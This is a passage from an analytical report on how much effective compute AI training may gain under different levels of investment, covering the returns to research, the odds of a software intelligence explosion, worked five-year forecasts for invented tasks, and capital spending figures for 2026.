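Forecasters still make this assumption. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, considers a developer whose physical budget stays the same each year while efficiency doubles β times a year. The total computation accumulated after t years, as a multiple of the starting amount, is

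C(t) = 1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β × ln 2)

Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time corresponds to a β of 0.75. At that rate, the formula gives about 350 times the starting amount after ten years, compared with 11 times if efficiency never improves. Under the scaling exponent Lu uses, the reducible part of a language model's loss falls by 31% with the efficiency gains and 14% without them.

So nearly all the growth in computation comes from an efficiency trend measured while research budgets were rising. Lu holds only the physical budget constant, and research spending could in principle keep growing, but his formula has no term for it. (He also applies the ImageNet rate to work done per unit of energy, which Hernandez and Brown did not measure.)

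### Rates that depend on research effort

Davidson's 2023 model uses the same kind of training requirement as Cotra's but treats software progress differently. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating them all. The inputs to research depend on the share of tasks automated and on the computing power available for experiments and for running AI workers. A version of Jones's research model converts those inputs into algorithmic efficiency. Greater efficiency raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the research.

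If spending slows in a model like this, chips for experiments and AI workers accumulate more slowly. Research effort then grows more slowly, and algorithmic progress slows in turn, unless automation compensates.

Davidson's results show that a poor estimate of the rate of progress can outweigh improvements to a model's structure. Making research effort explicit and adding automation moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into the same model, the date moved to 2030, a larger shift than the structural changes had produced.

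*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, also links software progress to research, but it simulates investment as well. Investment pays for computation, more capable AI automates more work, and the additional output allows further investment. Adjustment costs make it expensive to expand computing capacity quickly. Research improves both hardware and algorithmic efficiency, so a fall in research spending should slow algorithmic progress and, with it, the growth of computing resources.

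According to Epoch AI's documentation, users can add investor uncertainty and positive externalities from research, which are benefits to parties other than the funder. A company that can't keep the full benefit of its research has less reason to fund it.

The AI Futures model separates the effort of writing code from "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. It assumes that AI systems' research taste improves as effective training compute grows. Once AI makes coding fast, computing power for experiments becomes the main constraint, so a slowdown in chip purchases would slow research even if coding labour were unlimited. The size of this effect is very uncertain, and the forecasters' 90% interval for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour covers a hundredfold range.

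| Model | What algorithmic efficiency depends on | What happens when spending slows |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Time, up to a cap | The rate of improvement stays the same |
| Davidson, 2023 | Research effort, including AI workers and experiment compute | Progress slows after research inputs do, unless automation compensates |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Research effort, with investment simulated in the model | Algorithmic progress and chip purchases both slow |
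| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Coding labour, research taste and experiment compute | Experiment compute becomes a tighter limit |

In the three later models, training scale matters because larger runs produce AI systems that are better at research. Ho says in his essay for Epoch AI that he knows of no model of self-reinforcing software progress that also treats larger training runs as a direct source of algorithmic gains. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that larger runs do produce such gains directly.

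### A wrong rate or a wrong structure

Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's approach was mostly sound and that one badly estimated number spoiled the forecast. The evidence for the bad estimate is stronger than the evidence for the approach. A rate of 1.3x a year was clearly too low. But spending on AI rose steeply between 2020 and 2025, so a model with a constant rate of 3x a year and a model in which growing research effort produces 3x a year would both have fitted the period. Their predictions would differ only if investment slowed. The recalculated date of 2030 isn't evidence for the model's structure either, because it can't be checked yet.

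Cotra's model had one structural fault that was visible early. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that it used single fixed values for algorithmic efficiency and the price of computation instead of ranges that could change over time. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. A range for the algorithmic rate would have mattered most, because errors in a growth rate compound.

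Published assessments have since become more cautious about predicting a single path. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current pace, or, if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, accelerate dramatically.

### Research effort without more staff

Until recently, a company that wanted more research had to hire people or buy chips for their experiments. It can now also run AI systems as researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing all their own code, to copying short pieces from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same document's figure that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In tests of research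 decisions, Anthropic's Claude models won half of their comparisons with human researchers in 2025, and a newer model won 64% in April 2026.

Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and AI systems remain uneven at research. The developers report that their models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

AI labour changes the relationship between spending and algorithmic progress. More efficient methods let a company train better AI researchers with the same chips, or run more of them. Suppose AI systems do all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the research they can do. Research effort is then proportional to algorithmic efficiency A, and the Jones model becomes

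growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as efficiency rises if λ is larger than β, or equivalently, if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and progress becomes twice as fast after ten doublings of efficiency. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and progress slows to half its original pace over the same ten doublings.

Researchers call the accelerating case a "software intelligence explosion". Algorithms could improve faster and faster while spending on chips and staff stayed flat, so progress would no longer depend on investment in the usual way.

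Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for limited computing power and for AI becoming more capable. It estimates about a 60% chance that software progress would keep accelerating, at least for a time, once AI could do all AI research. Acceleration could not continue forever, and Forethought's researchers estimate that training a system with 10^28 operations could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the efficiency of human learning, with some further gains possible after that.

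In an earlier analysis, Forethought identified two obstacles to AI progress. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI may take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress but thinks better algorithms might overcome them, because they also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

### Ho's argument in both directions

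Ho argues that the evidence on software progress changes the odds of such an explosion in two opposite ways. Earlier estimates of r assumed that software improved 3x a year, so his guess of 10x implies a higher r. He says the correction could raise r several-fold, though Cunningham and colleagues' method only about doubles r.

His other correction lowers r, because earlier estimates credited researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. In a software intelligence explosion, training computation would grow slowly by definition, so most of those gains would disappear.

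Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which AI capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training computation and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer also increases T, so AI researchers could make discoveries that nobody had the computing power to use.

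Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before examining the evidence, but he doesn't rule it out. He gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in one year. AI researchers might find methods that work well without larger training runs, though he suspects such methods are hard to find because otherwise people would have found more of them already. He notes that AI capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. He attributes this mainly to better data, which may depend less on scale.

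### Forethought's reply on data

If better data drives much of software progress, a shortage of data could limit further progress. In September 2026, Forethought argued that such a shortage would slow an explosion without preventing acceleration. The forecasts extrapolate improvements that let developers reach the same capability with less computation and data, so they do not require the quantity of data to keep growing. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments.

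Data quality is a more serious problem. Developers have improved it by filtering text and by paying experts to demonstrate their work, but this only brings it closer to the best that people can produce. Beyond that point, AI systems would have to create better examples themselves. They would also have no human-written material about the new methods they invented, whereas current models learn about the Transformer from a vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs written by people.

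Forethought's central argument is that these handicaps apply about equally to each stage of progress. Suppose successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If data problems make each one take 50% longer, the improvements take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates.

The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If data problems left the first step unchanged but made the second twice as long and the third four times as long, every step would take 12 months. The essay gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, including that checking the answer to a hard problem is often easier than solving it, but it has no measurements from AI systems working far beyond human level.

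The essay also concedes that scale dependence could "very plausibly block" an explosion, though it treats this as a shortage of computing power rather than data. If holding training computation constant halved r, Forethought's earlier median of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, well below the threshold.

### Cunningham and colleagues' calibration

A high r is not enough by itself, because better algorithms must also make AI systems more useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three quantities and ask whether the result is above 1:

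r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They take r to be 1 and estimate the last quantity at 6.5 from how scores have risen with training computation. The condition then holds if one more index point raises research effort by at least 15% (1/6.5).

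Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models 16 index points apart to estimate how close AI companies are to the threshold. Evidence on whether the older model, from early 2025, made engineers more productive was inconclusive. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain from using AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and research effort should rise by less than individual productivity because research also needs chips. But they think the gain per point has been increasing, so the average may understate the current value.

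Their result is sensitive to r, and therefore to both of Ho's corrections. The first row below is their own calculation. The other rows are calculated with the same formula, using Ho's rate of software progress and Forethought's guess that scale dependence halves r.

| Software progress per year | Scale dependence | r | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | ignored | 1.0 | 15% |
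| 3x | halves r | 0.5 | 31% |
| 10x | ignored | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10x | halves r | 1.05 | 15% |

With Ho's rate and no correction for scale, a gain of 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Correcting for scale returns the threshold to its original value. A more modest productivity gain would be below the threshold in every row. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, and even a doubling over 16 points is only 4.4% a point.

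A separate formula in the paper supports the same conclusion. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by the value of a more capable model relative to more copies of the same model. Estimates from 2023 put that value at 0.15 to 0.3. For the product to reach the 15% threshold, running AI researchers would have to take up at least half of research spending. The companies do not publish this share.

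Two of the researchers, Cunningham and Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further research becomes harder. In its model, a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up. Rapid progress in the model can also come from other sources, such as heavier spending, so it would not be enough to show that a long acceleration had begun.

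Acceleration might also be brief if AI can improve only some parts of the training process. Suppose two necessary processes each use half the computation, and AI systems eliminate almost all the computation in one of them. Overall efficiency nearly doubles, but it can't improve much further until someone improves the other process. AI labour is likely to help most with tasks where a computer can check the result using little computation, such as making code run faster, and less with new network designs that researchers must test in large training runs.

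Cunningham and colleagues also describe an economic loop that could let spending keep pace with better algorithms. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models more capable. This would ease the limit from scale dependence, because training computation would grow too. They expect this loop to work more slowly than the software loop. AI companies' revenue has grown about 3x a year, but outside investors still provide most of the money they spend, so a loss of investor confidence could slow the loop even while models were improving.

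## A forecast worked through for different levels of investment

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate how much effective compute will grow over five years for three AI tasks. The tasks and their figures are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. For each task, a developer spends the same amount every year on its largest training run. Computation per dollar doubles every two years, so after five years the same money buys 2^(5/2), or about 5.7, times as much physical computation.

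The tasks differ in how fast their algorithms improve. Task A receives heavy, fast-growing research investment, and its algorithmic efficiency rises 3x a year, the usual estimate for language models. Task B has almost no research of its own, but half of task A's gains on a logarithmic scale, or about 1.7x a year, can carry over to it. Nobody works on task C's algorithms, and research on other tasks doesn't improve them.

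| Task | Algorithmic gain per year | Algorithmic gain over five years | Hardware gain | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3x | 3^5 = 243x | 5.7x | 1,375x |
| B | 1.73x | 3^2.5 = 15.6x | 5.7x | 88x |
| C | none | 1x | 5.7x | 5.7x |

A forecaster who applied task A's rate to task C would overestimate its effective compute in year five by a factor of 243. With only hardware improving, task C would take almost 21 years to reach the forecast level. To make up the difference with money, the developer would have to spend $243 million on a training run instead of $1 million. Applying task A's rate to task B would be a smaller mistake, since task B would reach the level forecast for year five in about eight years.

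Even if spending on training runs stays flat, research spending has to grow quickly to sustain task A's progress of 3x a year. If the returns to research, r, are 1, research effort has to triple every year, so after five years it is 243 times as large. If r is 2, effort has to grow 15.6-fold over the same five years.

### If research effort stops growing

Now suppose that research effort on task A grew fast enough in the past to triple algorithmic efficiency each year, but then stays at last year's level for five years. Algorithmic efficiency is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power r.

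If r is 1, cumulative effort has been tripling every year. Taking the total so far as 1, it was 1/3 a year ago, so the past year added 2/3. Adding 2/3 a year for five more years brings the total to 4.33. Algorithmic efficiency therefore rises 4.3x, less than the 5.7x from hardware.

If r is 2, cumulative effort has been growing by only 1.73x a year. The past year's effort therefore makes up 1 − 1/1.73, or 42%, of the total so far, and five more years at the same level would bring the total to 3.11 times what it is now. Squaring that gives a 9.7x gain from algorithms, which is still more than hardware contributes.

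| Years since effort stopped growing | Algorithms, r = 1 | Algorithms, r = 2 | Hardware | Algorithms if effort had kept growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7x | 2.0x | 1.4x | 3x |
| 2 | 2.3x | 3.4x | 2.0x | 9x |
| 3 | 3.0x | 5.1x | 2.8x | 27x |
| 4 | 3.7x | 7.2x | 4.0x | 81x |
| 5 | 4.3x | 9.7x | 5.7x | 243x |

With an r of 1, hardware overtakes algorithms during the fourth year. With an r of 2, this takes about nine years.

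When r is 1, the gains from algorithms and hardware are so close that the larger one depends on whether future effort is held at the past year's average or at its year-end rate. The year-end rate is higher because effort tripled over the year. At that rate, the five-year gains from algorithms are 6.5x and 14x, and algorithms remain slightly ahead of hardware even when r is 1. Algorithmic progress slows sharply in either case. In the fifth year, algorithms gain only about 1.2x when r is 1, compared with 1.41x from hardware.

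Whether effort or the budget stays flat matters more. Cheaper chips let researchers run more experiments for the same money. In the extreme case where research effort is all computation, effort would still grow 1.41x a year on a flat budget, and task A would gain 12x to 16x with an r of 1. Salaries don't fall in this way, so the gain from a real research programme would probably be between 4x and 16x.

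These calculations also assume a λ of 1 in the Jones model, meaning that researchers don't duplicate each other's work. With λ and β both at 0.5, r is still 1, but five years of flat effort yield 10x to 14x. So r alone does not determine the effect of a funding freeze.

### If training runs stop growing

If developers hold the size of training runs fixed, rather than their spending on them, better chips only make the same run cheaper, and effective compute grows by the algorithmic gain alone.

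In the decomposition by Gundlach and colleagues, improvements that work equally well at every scale account for only 2.6x of the 3,360x gain over the eleven years to 2023. That is 2.6^(1/11), or 1.09x a year. Over five years, that compounds to 1.5x, compared with 243x at the usual rate of 3x a year.

Even 1.09x may be too high, because the 2.6x includes an assumed constant 2x gain from mixture of experts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a gain of 7x at 10^22 operations and another that found 20x at 10^20. The studies disagree about the gain's size, but in both it grows with computation. Without mixture of experts, the scale-independent part is 1.3x over eleven years, or about 1.02x a year.

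But the 2.6x leaves out better data and any new invention as important as the Transformer. Patel and Han's figure for the Dwarkesh Podcast, which includes better data, is 1.57x a year. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency at a constant 10^18 operations rose 155x between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer.

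| What continues to improve at a fixed training scale | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-independent methods, without mixture of experts | 1.02x | 1.1x |
| Scale-independent methods, with mixture of experts | 1.09x | 1.5x |
| Public model recipes and data, in small models | 1.57x | 9.5x |
| Methods, including a switch as large as LSTM to Transformer | 1.9x | 23x |

How well a cap on training runs would limit AI development depends on which of these rates is correct. One proposed international agreement, which Forethought discusses, would set the cap at 10^24 operations and assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, a run at the cap after five years would match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 operations using today's methods, which is why the proposal also restricts research. At a rate of 1.09x a year, it would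 match a run of only 1.5 × 10^24. Forethought concludes that scale dependence makes a cap more effective and restrictions on research less necessary.

Forethought also gives a reason to distrust all these fixed-scale rates. Larger runs may allow researchers to find whole groups of improvements that nobody could have found with smaller ones. If so, improvements could be more or less plentiful at 10^27 operations than at 10^18, and past rates are a poor guide to progress at either scale.

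### Counting growth in computation only once

The first calculation for task A combined flat spending with an algorithmic rate that researchers had estimated while training computation was growing rapidly. If larger runs produced part of that 3x rate, the 1,375x result is too high.

A rough correction is possible. Suppose half of the 3x, in logarithms, came from better methods and data at a fixed scale and the other half from larger runs. Forethought's comparison, in which the doubling time lengthens from about 7 months to 13 when computation is constant, implies roughly that split. The fixed-scale half continues at 1.73x a year. The half that depends on scale was also 1.73x a year when computation grew 4.1x a year, the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. With flat spending, computation grows only 1.41x a year, so this part falls to

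1.73^(ln 1.41 / ln 4.1) = 1.14x a year

Multiplying the two parts gives 1.98x a year. Over five years, algorithmic efficiency rises 31x and effective compute about 173x, an eighth of the original estimate. The even split is only a guess, but if some improvements depend on scale, the correction must be downward.

A forecaster who expects spending on training runs to keep growing does not need this correction, because the conditions that produced the 3x rate would continue. The mistake is to assume slower growth in computation while keeping the full historical rate of algorithmic progress.

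### Which input matters most

The hardware rate hardly affects the result. Epoch AI's long-run figure for computation per dollar, which doubles every 2.5 years, gives 4x over five years. The 49% annual growth in its chip-sales data gives 7.3x.

Estimates of the algorithmic rate vary much more. Bengio and colleagues say that studies of language models are consistent with anything from 2x to 6x a year. Patel and Han estimate 1.57x, while Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10x.

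| Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute with 4x from hardware | With 5.7x | With 7.3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | 38x | 54x | 70x |
| 2x | 128x | 181x | 235x |
| 3x | 972x | 1,375x | 1,785x |
| 6x | 31,000x | 44,000x | 57,000x |
| 10x | 400,000x | 566,000x | 734,000x |

Across each row, the hardware estimate changes the result by a factor of 1.8. Raising the algorithmic rate from 2x to 6x a year changes it by a factor of 243, the same as the difference between tasks A and C. So a forecaster gains little by refining the hardware estimate while the algorithmic rate is this uncertain.

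People easily underestimate how fast these rates compound. Bengio and colleagues write that at the upper end of current estimates, models could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less computation by 2030. Over four years, a saving of 10x to 100x corresponds to 1.8x to 3.2x a year, which is the lower part of their range. Four years at 6x a year would give about 1,300x.

Growth in spending can matter as much as algorithms. Training costs for frontier language models have grown 3.5x a year, and five more years at that pace would multiply them by 525. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation for a current frontier run costs about $500 million, so a run would then cost about $263 billion. Extending the trend in training computation for five years therefore means assuming that someone will pay that much.

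### Choosing a rate for a real task

Forecasters rarely have a measured rate of algorithmic progress for a real task, so they have to use one from similar cases. A similar subject is a poor basis for choosing those cases. For example, recognising defects in a factory's products looks like image classification, but its research funding and training budget may be closer to those of a mature optimisation problem.

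The following rates all come from evidence described in earlier sections.

| Historical case | Investment at the time | Gain per year | Equivalent over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | Rising fast, with ever larger training runs | 2.7x | 143x |
| Image classification, 2012–2019 | Rising, with many researchers | 1.68x | 13x |
| CIFAR-10 speed records since 2019 | Mostly a few enthusiasts | 1.29x | 3.5x |
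| Mixed-integer programming, 2001–2020 | Specialised companies in a mature field | 1.23x | 2.8x |
| Median textbook problem, a million items | Mostly unknown | 1.15x | 2.0x |
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | Specialised companies in a mature field | 1.12x | 1.8x |

The last four rates are imperfect proxies for training efficiency, but they suggest that task C's rate of zero is a lower limit rather than a typical value, because slow-moving fields gained 2x to 4x in five years. However, the most neglected tasks have no record, and some may have gained nothing.

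Both the level of investment and its growth should affect the choice. A task with a large but flat budget belongs with the frozen-effort example, not with the language models of 2012 to 2023. Progress on a small task whose funding has just risen tenfold may be fast for a few years, especially if nobody has yet applied standard techniques to it, and then slow down. The forecaster should also consider the size of the training runs, because improvements that depend on scale will do little for a task whose developers can afford only small runs.

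#### Spillovers make the interval wider

For a neglected task, the main uncertainty is often how much of the progress on other tasks carries over to it. If another task improves 3x a year and the neglected task improves at a fraction s of that rate, measured in logarithms, the neglected task improves by a factor of 3^(5s) over five years. That is 4x if s is a quarter, 15.6x if it is a half, and 62x if it is three quarters.

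Some facts about a task help narrow the range. Borrowing should be easy if the task uses the same kind of network as a well-funded task, at a similar size, and suitable data already exists. It should be harder if the networks are tiny or if each new example requires a laboratory experiment or an expert's time.

Task B, the neglected task, has a lower central estimate than task A but a wider interval once uncertainty about the share is included. Forecasters commonly make the mistake of giving it a narrower interval because its central estimate is lower. With rates of 2x to 6x for task A and a share of exactly one half, task B's gain would lie between 5.7x and 88x, a 16-fold range. But nobody knows the share exactly, and if it could be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters, the gain could be anywhere from 2.4x to about 830x. That range is nearly 350-fold, compared with 243-fold for task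 A.

#### Investment comes first in the forecast

Investment affects training computation, research effort and the gains that depend on scale, so a forecast that is too high or too low for one of these inputs will tend to be wrong in the same direction for the others. With flat research effort and flat training spending, an r of 1 gives task A 25x more effective compute after five years (4.3 × 5.7). If research effort and training costs both keep growing at their past rates, the total is about 720,000x. Treating the inputs as independent would understate the probability of either outcome.

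Bengio and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI investments fail to produce enough revenue and companies cut spending. Growth in training computation would then slow, and capability gains would depend more heavily on algorithmic progress. But if algorithmic progress also needs investment, it would slow at the same time. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think growth in AI capabilities may be more brittle than people commonly assume.

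A more useful way to forecast is to lay out a few paths for investment, assign each a probability, and then choose an algorithmic rate for each. Suppose task A's research effort grows for two more years and then levels off. Efficiency rises 9x in the first two years. With an r of 1, it rises another 3x over the three flat years, for a five-year gain of 27x. With an r of 2, the five-year gain is 46x. Both gains are far below 243x, even though investment never falls.

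### The outlook for investment in late 2026

In late 2026, spending on AI infrastructure was still growing quickly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital equipment and buildings in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, up from about $640 billion in their January plans.

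Fitzgerald also reports that the third-quarter total was 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024. They therefore spent about $250 billion in 2024, and their spending is growing roughly 1.7x a year, much more slowly than frontier training costs. Training costs can grow faster than total capital spending for a while by taking up a larger share of it, but not indefinitely.

Plans for 2027 are higher again. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) puts Alphabet's spending that year above $300 billion, although the company's finance chief promised only a large increase. The same site's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reports that Alphabet has made $924 billion of purchase commitments. Companies with commitments this large would find it hard to stop spending suddenly.

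There are also signs that the growth has limits. Oracle, another large data-centre builder, expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to the same report. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their incoming cash. Five of the companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Spending that depends on borrowing is more exposed to higher interest rates or a loss of confidence among lenders.

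Supply is already a constraint. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter instead of the $50 billion it had planned, and 聯合新聞網 quotes the company as saying that outside suppliers of computing capacity had delivered late. Microsoft also expects to pay more for memory and storage. Late deliveries delay the computation that spending buys, and higher component prices mean that part of any increase in spending adds no computing capacity.

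Capital spending is an imperfect measure of investment in training and research because it also covers chips for serving customers. A company that paused its largest training runs could keep building data centres at full speed, so the pause would not show up in the spending figures. A forecaster should treat a long pause as a period when training scale is frozen, and research effort is too if the experiments stop.

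Data is a separate budget. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho writes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments where models practise tasks. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Ho doesn't break the spending down by task, and a forecaster would need that breakdown to tell a task like A from a task like B.

Growing investment through 2027 is a reasonable central assumption for language models, but the later years of a five-year forecast are much less certain. These figures don't cover tasks outside the companies' main interests. Developers working on those tasks will benefit from cheaper chips and some borrowed methods, but they can't assume that companies spending a trillion dollars on data centres will also fund the data or research they need.

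### From effective compute to capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish a model's performance, measured directly by metrics such as loss, from its capabilities, meaning the problems it can solve in the real world. Effective compute predicts performance fairly well but predicts capabilities much less well.

Even performance rises far more slowly than effective compute. For language models, the removable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−κ), where C is effective compute. Lu sets κ at 0.063. Gundlach and colleagues' modern Transformer gave 0.093, and they note that Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. If all three invented tasks followed such a law, the removable loss would fall by these amounts over five years:

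| Task | Growth in effective compute | κ = 0.063 | κ = 0.093 | κ = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,375x | 37% | 49% | 67% |
| B | 88x | 25% | 34% | 50% |
| C | 5.7x | 10% | 15% | 23% |

At the end of the forecast, task A has 243 times as much effective compute as task C, but with the smallest exponent its remaining loss is only 29% lower. An error in the algorithmic rate therefore affects a forecast of performance less than a forecast of effective compute. Uncertainty about the exponent also makes the performance forecast less certain, since task B improves more with the largest exponent than task A does with either of the smaller ones.

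The value of a lower loss depends on the task. For software, one way to convert the gains is to use Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's exponent of 0.454 for time horizons. A model with a one-hour horizon would then reach about 27 hours with task A's gain, 8 hours with task B's and 2 hours with task C's. There is no reason to expect the same exponent in other fields, such as medical diagnosis.

Some capabilities appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of models improving sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. No estimate of training efficiency would have predicted that gain, because it came from a change in how people used the models.

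Other tasks leave little room for improvement. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, as Pilz, Heim and Brown point out, so a further thousandfold gain in effective compute would barely help their users. Technical progress can also continue after it stops adding commercial value. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though, according to Bengio and colleagues, it had improved about as much as expected from its training compute.

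Distillation is another reason that effective compute can fail to predict capability. Ho notes that if the largest existing model took 10^25 operations to train, distilling it with another 10^25 operations would not produce a more capable model. A forecaster who multiplies a frontier training budget by an efficiency gain from distilled models will predict capabilities that distillation cannot produce.

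A high score on a capability test also doesn't guarantee that a system is ready for practical use. Bengio and colleagues warn that 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark doesn't mean a model can build working software. In healthcare, they report, systems that match human diagnosticians in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors. That delay is as long as the whole forecast period in this example, and cheaper training would do little to shorten it.
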